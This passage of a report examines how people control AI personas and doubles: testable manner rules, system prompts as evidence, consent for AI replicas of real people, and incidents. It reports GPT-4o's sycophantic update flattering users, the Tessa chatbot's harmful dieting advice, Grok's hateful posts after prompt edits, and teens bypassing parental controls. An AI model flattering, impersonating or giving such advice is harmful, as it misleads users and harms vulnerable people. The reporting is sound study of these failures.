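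When a chatbot does something its author dislikes, rewriting the rule helps only if the rule is badly written. The career chatbot's rule "Do not be overly agreeable" is badly written because two careful readers could disagree about whether a reply breaks it. Its rule "Only ask one question at a time" is clear, but the model still broke it in 39% of its replies.

Comparing two reviewers' labels is a good first check here too, because it can expose a vague rule. If both agree that the chatbot broke the rule, the wording is probably clear enough, and the cause is more likely to be the model or something else in the prompt.

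The next step is to repeat the same test messages several times with the rule and several times without it. If the counselor's simulated patient reveals a secret too early in 13 of 20 test conversations without her rule and in 12 of 20 with it, the rule is having little or no effect, as seems to have happened with the instruction to challenge users. She can then try the rule as the only instruction. If the patient now keeps the secret, another part of the prompt is interfering with the rule. If it still doesn't, she can try another model, which is how the teacher in the workshop found one that followed the rule.

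A rule about manner is easier to test once it describes something a reader can count. The first two rules in the table come from the career chatbot, and their rewrites are based on suggestions by Nepal and colleagues. The other two rules are hypothetical.

| Rule about manner | Version that people can check | What to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not be overly agreeable | Use at most one phrase of praise per reply, and none in a reply that asks for a decision | Replies that break either limit |
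| Ask gently challenging questions | In each session, raise one doubt about the user's plan that the user has not mentioned | Sessions with no such doubt |
| Be a guarded patient | Do not mention the divorce until the student has asked about home life in two separate messages | Conversations where the divorce comes up sooner |
| Be kind to newcomers | Answer a new member's question before making any joke | First replies that joke before answering, or never answer |

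To turn a complaint into a rule of this kind, the counselor needs to name a situation, an action and a limit. She can then test the rule on ten old conversations. If replies she thinks are fine break the rule, or the reply that annoyed her follows it, she needs to revise the rule before giving it to the chatbot.

Nepal and colleagues did not test their rewrites and don't promise that a model will follow them, but with these rewrites someone will notice if it doesn't. They doubt that any wording would have been enough to make this model raise challenges. They suggest giving a second model only the task of raising one counterpoint per session, and logging whether it did. The person who writes the instructions can ask for this in plain language, but an engineer has to build it.

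A chatbot can also satisfy a countable rule without behaving as the counselor wants. If the patient always mentions the divorce after exactly two questions, students will learn to ask two questions, which is not how people come to trust a counselor. The counselor should therefore keep the sentence about being guarded in the prompt to state what she wants, use the count to detect obvious failures, and read some of the conversations that passed.

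### Treating the prompt as proof

Governments have begun to treat system prompts as evidence of how a model behaves, and Neumann and colleagues examined two cases. A US executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and lets vendors support a claim of neutrality by disclosing the system prompt. Later guidance for agencies mentions system prompts in several places, but not in its section on evaluating models. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, goes further by having certain providers give the prompt to the model's evaluators, but it doesn't require them to keep a history of changes or repeat the evaluation when the prompt changes.

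To find out whether prompts deserve this confidence, Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers published between 2022 and 2025 and sorted their claims about what system-level instructions can achieve. The papers contradict each other on almost every point, so a regulator could find one to support almost any view of what a prompt does. Some report that ranking instructions by priority keeps a model's behavior consistent, while others report that models sometimes follow the lower-ranking instruction more reliably. Some found that assigning a persona works well, while others found its effect close to random. The review doesn't settle which claims are right, and much of the research used models that operators have since replaced.

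Neumann and colleagues warn that relying on a prompt's text can create a "compliance illusion", much like the newspaper editor's false sense of control. They recommend pairing the text with evidence of what the system does, and recording each change and the reason for it. A school or a Discord community can do this on a small scale by saving the date, the prompt and the model's name with each batch of conversations. Without that record, an overseer who finds a bad reply from last month can't tell whether the chatbot broke her rule or answered before she wrote it.

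## Evidence on AI versions of real people and the control those people have

How much control a person has over her AI double depends mostly on who made it and whose account it runs in.

### Who holds the account and the logs

Some people run their own AI double. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a double that its lead author made of himself from ten years of messages. He kept the raw messages on his own device, chose which conversations to leave out, and ran the double through his own Google developer account. But even he can't run the same double again, because the team destroyed the processed messages when the study ended and Google has since retired the model.

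Other people, like the author in the earlier example, license a double to a company, which then holds the account and the log. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has agreements with two AI voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ, that let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how the companies use their voices. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) finds it unclear how far these agreements protect actors.

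A company can also shut down an AI version of a real person. In September 2023, Meta introduced chatbots with the personas of celebrities such as Tom Brady and Snoop Dogg. It later dropped them and focused on tools that let users make their own chatbots, according to *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025).

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's platforms hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots posing as Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities without their permission. Users had made many of them, and a Meta employee had made at least three. The maker of an unauthorized bot writes its instructions, and the platform holds the conversations. The celebrity has access to neither, and may learn of the bot only from a fan or a journalist.

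When the person has died, a relative or a company makes all the decisions. The table shows the usual arrangement in each case, though contracts and products vary.

| How the double came about | Who holds the account | Who holds the logs | What the represented person can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person runs it | The person, as a customer of a model provider or platform | The person, if the product keeps logs and shows them | Edit the instructions and documents, or switch it off |
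| The person licensed it | The company that bought the license | The same company | Whatever the contract allows |
| Someone copied the person | The maker, on a platform's service | The platform, and sometimes the maker | Complain to the platform or go to court |
| The person has died | A relative, a stranger or a company | Usually the company | Nothing beyond what they arranged while alive |

### What AI resurrection products tell the public

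*Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) is the most thorough survey of the last group. It covers 93 products that create a lasting digital presence of a person or animal, or supply the means to create one. Of these, 53 were for deceased people: 29 afterlife services and 24 static memorials. Another 17 were for deceased pets. The remaining 23 were persona platforms, companion chatbots, and voice or likeness tools that people could also use for this purpose.

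The researchers read each product's public pages, such as its terms, help pages, prices and app-store listing. They did not open accounts, upload anything or ask a company to remove a double. They called the information about a control "thin" if it was absent, vague or generic, or if a reader had to contact the company to learn how the control worked.

| Thin public information about | Deceased people (53) | Deceased pets (17) | Related tools (23) | All (93) |
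| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may authorize the double | 51 | 17 | 14 | 82 |
| How to object to it | 49 | 15 | 18 | 82 |
| Deleting or exporting it | 45 | 12 | 20 | 77 |
| Where its statements come from | 19 | 6 | 19 | 44 |

Static memorials are not chatbots, so including them could distort the first column. All 24 had thin information about authorization, but so did 27 of the 29 afterlife services. The result for these services, which might speak as a dead person, is almost as bad as the overall one.

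Some of the totals reflect a strict standard. In 65 of the 93 products, the evidence of permission was either just the uploader's word (53) or unclear (12). The figure of 82 also includes products whose pages didn't explain what happens when relatives disagree, which is a lot to expect of a small company's website. Of the 82 products with thin information about objections, 52 had a general form for reporting problems and 12 gave an email address. Only 18 offered no visible route. But a dead man's sister can't learn from a general form what evidence she needs, who will decide, or whether the double will keep talking in the meantime. Only 11 products described a clearer procedure for impersonation or removal.

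Customers could ask for deletion in 53 products and delete their account in another 16, but only 15 offered a clear way to export everything. A widow who wants to leave a service without one may have to choose between paying indefinitely and losing recordings she has nowhere else.

The products did best on sources, mainly because 45 of them used only scripts or recordings. Only four others showed which documents a generated statement came from. Labeling a reply as AI-generated doesn't help a grandson check whether his grandfather ever held the opinion he has just heard.

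One person coded nearly all of this, with no second coder, and the search relied mainly on English terms. The researchers had low confidence in 20 of the products, but excluding them barely changes the results. For example, 64 of the other 73 products (88%) had thin information about authorization, the same share as in the full set.

Customers may find good controls after logging in, so the survey doesn't show that the companies lack them. But a relative without an account can't log in, and neither can a living person whom someone has copied, so in practice they can't use a control that the public pages don't mention.

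When two people have cared for the same dog, one of them may use their shared photographs to create a pet memorial that makes the dog "speak". The account holder then makes the decisions alone, and none of the 17 products explained what the other person could do about it. Siblings with a dead parent's letters could easily face the same problem.

### Why permission at the start is not enough

Even a person who agreed to an AI double may not have agreed to what it later becomes. Shi and DiFranzo compare four cases that differ in how much the person took part.

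James Vlahos recorded about a dozen hour-long interviews with his terminally ill father, John, and used them to build a program called Dadbot. It answered with stories, jokes, songs and recordings that James had selected. When it had no suitable answer, it often failed in an obvious way. John's consent was clear, and so was the source of most of what the program said in his name. But the public record doesn't show that John set any rules about who could change or delete the program after his death.

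Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases and told stories about his life for a company called Eternos. Its software could then give new answers in his voice, partly by using other companies' language models. Bommer could consent only to the system he tried, since later models didn't exist yet. A German newspaper reported that the AI double would belong to his wife and that she could delete it. She was unsure whether she would use it.

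Joshua Barbeau used a service called Project December to simulate his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, from old messages and a short description. He knew her well enough to judge whether the simulation sounded like her. Most of the text the program produced was made up. There is no public record that she agreed to be simulated.

In the fourth case, strangers made videos in which the dead Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang greeted his fans. His father said in March 2024 that nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted the video removed. According to later reports, it was taken down, but Shi and DiFranzo could not establish whether every platform had removed it or whether anyone had prevented new uploads.

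Pistilli and Trevelin explain why a living person's consent has similar limits. One is the scope problem. An actor who lends a voice to audiobooks can't foresee every sentence a model might produce in that voice, including political endorsements or financial advice. Another is the temporality problem. A person can withdraw consent, but a model already trained on her data will still carry traces of that data. Removing them completely would require retraining the model, which is slow and expensive.

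The second problem is less serious for many personas, because their operators don't train a model on the person. The author's publisher, for example, could delete her essays and the system prompt in minutes. The scope problem remains, because the model will improvise when a reader asks about something the essays don't cover.

An operator can prevent a persona from improvising by giving it only recorded answers. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) describes doubles of Holocaust survivors that work this way, such as the Shoah Foundation's double of Pinchas Gutter. Software matches each visitor's question to the closest recorded answer. It can't answer questions that nobody thought to ask during recording, and it sometimes picks the wrong answer, but the survivor said every word it plays.

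### What people want to approve, limit or take back

Liu and colleagues asked living people what control they would want over AI clones of themselves. The researchers prepared a workbook illustrating eight imaginary products, including a clone that would chat with visitors to a person's profile, one that would like and comment on friends' posts, and one that would turn down invitations. They interviewed 14 users of Facebook, X or LinkedIn about having such a clone, and 18 of those users' friends about dealing with one.

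The researchers also built simple working clones of six participants, using GPT-4 and 100 of each person's messages. Three friends of each participant talked to the clone for five minutes, and the participant then read the conversations.

Participants were happiest to delegate routine work, such as keeping up with friends' posts. They were more reluctant to let a clone give opinions, especially on subjects they knew little about, because the post would stay online under their name. Many wanted to supervise the clone directly, partly because they expected it to misjudge its audience. One pointed out that a clone might address a new colleague as it would a childhood friend. Most also assumed they could decide what information the clone had, so they did not worry much about it revealing secrets.

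These wishes conflict with the reason for having a clone, which is to save time. If the author's double answered 200 readers a day and she spent half a minute approving each reply, the approvals would take her an hour and 40 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the clone works without step-by-step instructions but only expresses views the person already holds. The author could approve a list of topics and positions once, and have the double pass her any question outside it. She would still have to check whether the double kept to the list.

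Participants said that if their clone said something wrong to a friend, they would contact the friend themselves, explain that the clone had not represented them, and apologize. They blamed themselves for using the clone and the developers for building it badly.

But they might never hear about the mistake. The friends said they would usually ignore a minor error to avoid an awkward conversation, and would speak up only if it was serious and they were close to the person. Strangers would have even less reason to complain, and often wouldn't recognize an error. One friend asked a participant's clone about the worst movie she had watched, and it named *The Room*, a common answer online. The friend knew she had never seen it, but someone who had just found her profile would have believed the clone. Owners who wait for complaints will therefore learn of very few errors, so they need to read the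 log.

The interviews are better evidence of what worries people than of how they would behave. Most participants responded to drawings, none was older than 34, and the working clones were crude even for 2024. No participant had to decide whether to keep supervising a clone after the first month.

### Whether people can judge their own double

Most participants wanted their own clone to show them in a good light, but when they imagined talking to someone else's clone, they wanted it to be realistic. This supports the earlier concern that an author might approve a clone that is wittier and more patient than she is.

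The person a clone is judged against may also change. Some participants expected to copy their clone's better habits, or to feel pressure to behave like it so that they would seem consistent. Someone who has spent a year reading her clone's cheerful replies may no longer be sure how cheerful she was before.

None of these studies measured how accurately people judge their own doubles. Wellyanto and colleagues used a game called the Personal Imitation Game to test whether friends could tell a person from an imitation. A player exchanges text messages with a friend and someone pretending to be that friend, and has to say which is which after at most ten minutes. The three discuss an assigned problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the topic.

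The game is hard even without AI. In ten groups of three people who knew each other well, players identified their friend in 17 of 30 rounds, when guessing would give 15. Players who were wrong were still 72% confident on average, compared with 86% for those who were right. So, at least after a short conversation about an elephant, a friend who is sure that a double sounds right may not be a reliable judge.

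The researchers then used the lead author's double, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each reply, the software gave the model the 50 most relevant extracts from an archive of 434,085 messages, along with his personality test scores, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that one of the players was an AI.

| Who the friends had to choose between | Result | 95% confidence interval |
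| --- | --- | --- |
| The double and a human friend imitating him | Chose the double in 7 of 10 rounds | 40% to 89% |
| The man himself and the double | Chose the man in 13 of 20 rounds | 43% to 82% |

Neither result differs reliably from chance. The man would have needed to win at least 15 of the 20 rounds to show that friends could tell him from his double, so the experiment can't establish whether the double passed for him. He was also at a disadvantage because he was answering two conversations at once. Only six of the 20 friends said afterward that they had suspected an AI, and only when asked.

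The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. Several noticed that the double exaggerated his habits. It used too many emojis, opened three messages with "Yo bruh", and wrote "let's gooooo" early in a conversation when he usually saved it for the end. When one friend called it incompetent, it didn't push back, as the friend knew the real man would have.

The man had supplied the description of his own style, the personality scores and the autobiography. If he was wrong about himself, the double would have reproduced the error, and he would have been the person least likely to notice it. A friend or colleague could also read some of the replies to look for such errors.

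### Sounding like someone and answering as they would

The double in the game was much better at copying the man's style than at reacting as he would. Five of the seven friends who mistook it for him mentioned style as a reason. But when he brought up a shared trip to New Orleans, the double ignored it, although it had received the same message as the friend who recognized him by the trip. The game did not require anyone to find out whether the double shared his opinions.

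A larger project, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), tested answers instead of style. It compared people with "digital twins", language models given each person's answers to more than 500 survey questions. In 19 studies, the researchers asked the people and their twins new questions, such as how willing they would be to share a certain article or apply for a certain job. Wellyanto and colleagues report that, across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and those of their own twins was only about 0.20, and that the twins did only modestly better than a model given no information about the individual.

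A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins reproduced the differences between people perfectly, and 0 that they missed them entirely. At 0.20, the twins' answers to a typical question accounted for about 4% of the variation among people (0.20 squared is 0.04). The twins could not reach 1, because people don't answer the same question exactly the same way twice, but 0.20 is still low.

Twins can do badly on this measure and still look accurate. The project's other measure, accuracy, is calculated by dividing the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from one. If four people rate their interest in a job as 4, 5, 6 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and their twins answer 5, 4, 5 and 6, each twin is off by one point on a scale with a range of six. The accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. But the correlation is zero, because the twins'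 answers reflect what people in general say about the job and give no clue to which people were more interested than the others.

The author's double could fail in the same way. Asked about school uniforms, it might give a sensible answer that most essayists would accept, in her rhythm and with her favorite words, so readers would have no reason to doubt it. But if she holds an unusual view on uniforms, the answer would be wrong on a topic where readers would most want to know her opinion.

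Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Behavior*, scored these qualities separately. They had models imitate six social media influencers replying to followers' comments. An LLM judge with examples of each influencer's real behavior scored the replies out of 100 for facts, speaking style and reaction to the situation. The table shows the results for one influencer, averaged over four models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

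| Method | Facts | Style | Reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplest prompt | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| Prompt with retrieved examples of the influencer's facts, style and reactions | 96 | 59 | 78 |

The high score for facts probably doesn't mean that the models knew much about the influencer, because the judge took off points for errors and short replies to fans seldom contain facts that could be wrong. The models' reactions improved when the researchers described the influencer's reactions as a situation, a feeling and a response. For example, when a follower is hostile, this influencer gets angry and hits back. An expert could write rules in that form without technical help. The judge's scores agreed only moderately with people's, so the exact numbers matter less than the gap between the score for facts and the other scores.

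Making an AI version of a person sound more like them may not make it reflect their opinions more accurately. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a related experiment in which training a model on a person's messages captured their everyday chat style better, while looking up relevant messages captured their opinions and preferences better. The imitations also fooled strangers far more easily than acquaintances, and most people who talk to an AI version of a public figure are strangers to that figure.

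The author could test the double's opinions directly by taking 30 questions that readers had asked, writing down her own position on each before seeing the double's reply, and marking every reply that takes a position she rejects. Writing her positions first would keep a fluent reply from convincing her that she had always agreed with it. If she rejected none, by the rule of three, the true rate of such replies could still be as high as about 10%.

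### Removing a double and correcting it

The law mostly helps people get rid of an AI double. Under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, people can ask for access to their personal data, request its deletion and complain to a regulator. If a company relies on a person's consent, they can withdraw it at any time. The GDPR does not cover what individuals do with their own correspondence for purely personal purposes, so it may not help much against an ex-partner who makes a double at home from old messages.

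California passed two narrower laws in 2024. As Shi and DiFranzo summarize them, one covers digital replicas of dead people in certain expressive works, and the other restricts some contracts for replicas.

The United States has no general federal right of this kind. A bill called the NO FAKES Act would create one by giving people an intellectual property right to their voice and likeness, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill would also let people sue, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026, but Raw Story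 reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A right to one's voice and likeness suits videos and voice clones better than text. A chatbot that writes like the author and gives opinions in her name, but uses no picture or recording of her, may fall outside that right. The boundary is uncertain even for voices. Kozlovski and Makhortykh note that Scarlett Johansson refused OpenAI's request to use her voice in 2024, and that one of ChatGPT's voices still sounded strikingly like hers. They ask how close a resemblance has to be before a company needs consent.

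Removal is the right remedy for someone who never wanted an AI version of themselves. The celebrities in the Reuters report presumably had no interest in improving the bots that flirted in their names. For such cases, Wellyanto and colleagues propose a procedure modeled on copyright takedown notices, in which a person would file a claim of "identity infringement". It would need safeguards, since a politician could use it against a satirist.

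The author has a different problem. She likes having a double but wants it to stop defending an argument she gave up years ago. A right to removal lets her threaten to end the whole project, but it doesn't let her correct what the double says. In terms of the five tests, removal is a form of stopping, while correction requires her to see the conversations, change the instructions and check the result. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which works well for a wrong birth date in a file. But a double's false opinion may not be in any file, because the model generates it when a reader asks and may word it differently for the next reader.

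Shi and DiFranzo recommend remedies short of deleting an AI double. A company could pause a disputed voice while checking who authorized it, or remove one photograph and keep the rest of a memorial. It would have to accept objections from people without an account, keep a copy of the disputed material, and explain its decision. Relatives and others affected would get a hearing but no automatic veto. Nobody has tested whether these proposals would settle disputes.

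They would also help people who appear in somebody else's double. The archive behind the lead author's double contained messages from or to 2,949 other people, most of whom didn't know a model would read the messages. He removed names and sensitive conversations. Ordinary users may be less careful, and the tools are now easy to get. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. Critics objected that the other person in each conversation receives no notice and can't refuse.

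The best time for a living person to secure the power to correct their licensed double is before they sign the license. A legal right to their likeness would help indirectly, because a company that needs their permission has a reason to negotiate. They could ask for regular access to a random sample of the log, a deadline for the changes they request, and the results of a retest after each change. They could also ask for the right to suspend the double during a dispute and to approve any change of the underlying model.

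## Company records and incident reports on who can change or stop a persona

An author who negotiates the right to suspend her AI double will learn how well that right works only when something goes wrong. Several incidents since 2023 show who could change or stop a chatbot, and how quickly. The companies involved wrote much of the record themselves, often while apologizing, so it is more reliable about what happened than about who was to blame.

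### Whether testers' doubts can hold up a release

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

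OpenAI had run automated tests of the model's skills and behavior, and an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other people's. Both looked good. The company's own experts had also spent time talking to the model, which it calls a "vibe check". Some thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked it. The company chose to rely on the good test results rather than its testers' impressions.

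For the update, OpenAI trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check, because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. The A/B test figures that supported the release were weaker evidence because they included the same kind of ratings, which had probably helped cause the problem.

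After two days of watching how people used the model, OpenAI changed its system prompt late on Sunday, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The maker of a custom GPT could have added an instruction against flattery, but only OpenAI could restore the previous model. Makers may not have known why their personas had changed, because OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it prominently.

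OpenAI then promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an early testing phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These commitments give testers' doubts more weight but don't let testers block a release themselves.

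Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the vibe checks. But one incident can't show how often the testers would be right. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it does not say in its account how often testers doubted an update that turned out well. If they had doubted all five, giving them a veto would have stopped some good releases too.

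The testers were experienced model designers, but talking to a model and judging its manner requires no programming. An operator could likewise use a counselor's doubts without treating them as final. If she said the new version of a simulated patient "feels off," the operator would delay the release for a few days while she found the replies that bothered her and wrote down what they had in common. Someone could then count how often each version behaved that way.

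### Whether an organization can keep the bot it approved

In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, found that the vendor of its chatbot, Tessa, had turned it into a different chatbot from the one NEDA had approved. Tessa's technology was simpler than today's, but NEDA was in much the same position as any organization whose persona runs on another company's software.

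Researchers had built Tessa with NEDA's funding to help prevent eating disorders, and a company called Cass ran it for free. The version they tested could give only prewritten replies. "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails," said Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). In 2022, Cass added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers.

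Cass's chief executive said that NEDA's contract covered this upgrade. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, replied that Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both accounts could be true, since a contract can allow upgrades without requiring the vendor to describe each one.

The first recorded complaint came in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorders organization sent in screenshots. Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks such as chips, advice she thought encouraged diet culture. The wording soon disappeared. Cass said it came from the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. According to Cass, NEDA reported another bad answer in early 2023, this time from the new feature, and Cass fixed it. Thompson did not know which incident Cass meant.

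In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with such disorders. It soon recommended that she lose one or two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. Maxwell pointed out that this advice might sound harmless to most people but could feed an eating disorder. She sent NEDA her screenshots, and it took Tessa down less than 24 hours later.

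NEDA could therefore stop its bot quickly, but it had no reliable way to see what the bot did. Thompson told VentureBeat that 5,289 people had used Tessa and that NEDA "hadn't seen anything like that". If someone able to recognize bad advice had read all their conversations and found no bad advice, the rule of three would put the share of users affected below about 0.06%. Without such a review, the number of users is not evidence that Tessa was safe. Thompson also relayed Cass's report of unusual traffic that might have been an attack, but any visitor might ask Maxwell's opening question.

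NEDA could have detected the change without technical help. A bot with only prewritten replies should never produce a sentence that isn't in its script, so one unfamiliar answer would have shown that something had changed. An organization whose persona runs on a language model has no script to compare with, so it has to repeat a set of saved questions and look for changes in the persona's behavior.

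More recent personas depend on their platforms in similar ways. The man who built a double from his own messages can't run it again, partly because Google retired the model. Character.AI, whose users create characters and chat with them, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for people under 18. The company made this decision, not the users who had created the characters. Fortune (2025) reports that the change was due by November 25, after several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children.

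On October 12, 2026, Character.AI announced that it had entered bankruptcy and would wind down its platform if no suitable buyer appeared (Character.AI, *An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). On December 2, it selected a bid from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC for its brand, website, apps and AI models (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Character.AI expects the platform to keep running under the new owner. State regulators are still contesting the deal ahead of a December court hearing, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026).

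The sale leaves the makers of these characters, much like NEDA, dependent on a company whose plans they can't see. The buyer may change nothing. Users can export their data or delete their accounts, but they can't take the model with them, and a character may behave quite differently on another model.

Chat logs can also be sold. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 attorneys general moved to block the startup's planned sale out of concern for children's privacy. They say the data include chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. A conversation that someone agreed to let one company keep may therefore end up belonging to another.

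### What outsiders can do with published instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. Early on May 14, 2025, somebody changed its system prompt without authorization, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. One person who had asked about a baseball player's salary got an answer about attacks on white farmers, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours.

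xAI responded with three promises, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without a review, and it would have a team watching for bad answers around the clock. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI did not explain how an unauthorized person had been able to make the edit.

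Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages, some of them praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update had accidentally restored old instructions, which were active for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

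To find the cause, xAI tested the bot with instructions removed. A counselor can test her simulated patient in a similar way, with and without a rule. xAI blamed three instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply, and the third to answer "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

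Only the first of these instructions looks risky. A Discord moderator might well ask a community bot to match the tone of the conversation, and this would usually make the bot more pleasant to talk to. But xAI found that in hateful threads, the instruction led Grok to put the earlier posts ahead of its own values. Someone checking a prompt for offensive rules could easily approve this one. They would be more likely to notice the problem by testing the bot in a hostile thread.

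Someone auditing Grok from its published prompt might not be reading the prompt in use. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison reports that the line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI removed a different line from the public prompt on July 9. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

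Because the history was public, Willison could still find the gap in xAI's account, and readers could follow a later edit line by line. Willison reports that Grok 4 had been searching for Elon Musk's opinions when people asked for its own, and that xAI added an instruction to rely on "independent analysis". Anyone could read the instruction and then test it by asking Grok for its views.

Readers could not confirm that the published prompt was the one in use, and they could not block or reverse an edit. They also could not repeat the test xAI used to find the cause, which required running the live bot with lines missing from its prompt. X users influenced events by posting examples of what Grok had written, and xAI thanked them for helping to identify the problem. But only xAI could remove the old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours.

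### What parents' dashboards show

Several companies now offer parents a dashboard for their children's chatbot use. The table covers three of these dashboards and draws on OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights* and a copy of Character.AI's help page published by k-ID, which provides support for Character.AI's dashboard.

| | ChatGPT | Character.AI | Meta AI |
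| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a parent sees | The settings, and alerts about some serious safety concerns | How long the teen used the app, and when | Up to 10 broad topics from the past seven days |
| What a parent can change | Content safeguards, memory, voice, images, study mode and hours of access | Nothing | Time spent on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger |
| What a parent can't see | Any conversation | Any message or other activity in the app | The teen's messages and the chatbot's replies |

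Meta's topics are very broad. A question about helping a friend whose siblings ignore him appears as "Relationships", and so would a question about a teen's feelings for a chatbot. "Health and Well-being" covers both sports injuries and drug use. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta extended this kind of supervision to its separate Meta AI app in October 2026. Meta has also stopped teens from using its user-made AI characters, which probably limits their contact with personas more than a list of topics does.

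Character.AI seems to show parents less than it once did. The weekly email it introduced in March 2025 listed the characters a teen talked to most and the time spent with each, according to Futurism. The later help page mentions only screen time. A parent can't tell from screen time alone whether the teen was making a video or confiding in a character.

All three dashboards describe the child instead of the chatbot. An alert from ChatGPT may warn a father that his daughter could be in danger, but he won't learn whether ChatGPT comforted her or made things worse. OpenAI's support staff will not give him the transcript either. This is reasonable because a teenager may be asking about abuse at home or about being gay, and might ask nobody if a parent could read the answer. But it makes the dashboards of little use for auditing a persona.

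Outside testers can do some of that auditing on parents' behalf. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced a special mode for teenagers in August 2026. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about media, and gets some of its money from companies whose products it evaluates. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects.

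Tech Times UK reported that 450 safety prompts produced two alerts (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. According to the help page, alerts may not work for up to a few hours after linking, which might explain why some prompts on new accounts produced none. The figure also doesn't measure how often alerts fail, because not every prompt about safety should alert a parent. But if the institute is right that alerts depend on an account's history, a teen who mentions suicide for the first time is among the least likely to trigger one.

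The institute also found that ChatGPT failed to refer teens to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases where it should have. No parent could have learned this from a dashboard.

Teenagers can also get around the controls. On both ChatGPT and Character.AI, a teen can unlink the parent's account at any time. The parent receives a notice, but on ChatGPT the settings and alerts stop working. The institute's testers got out of parent-set study hours by deleting a prefix from the message box. Study hours don't apply to custom GPTs, so a student can switch to a persona that gives answers. The testers registered other accounts as adults and told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but the accounts never changed to the teen version.

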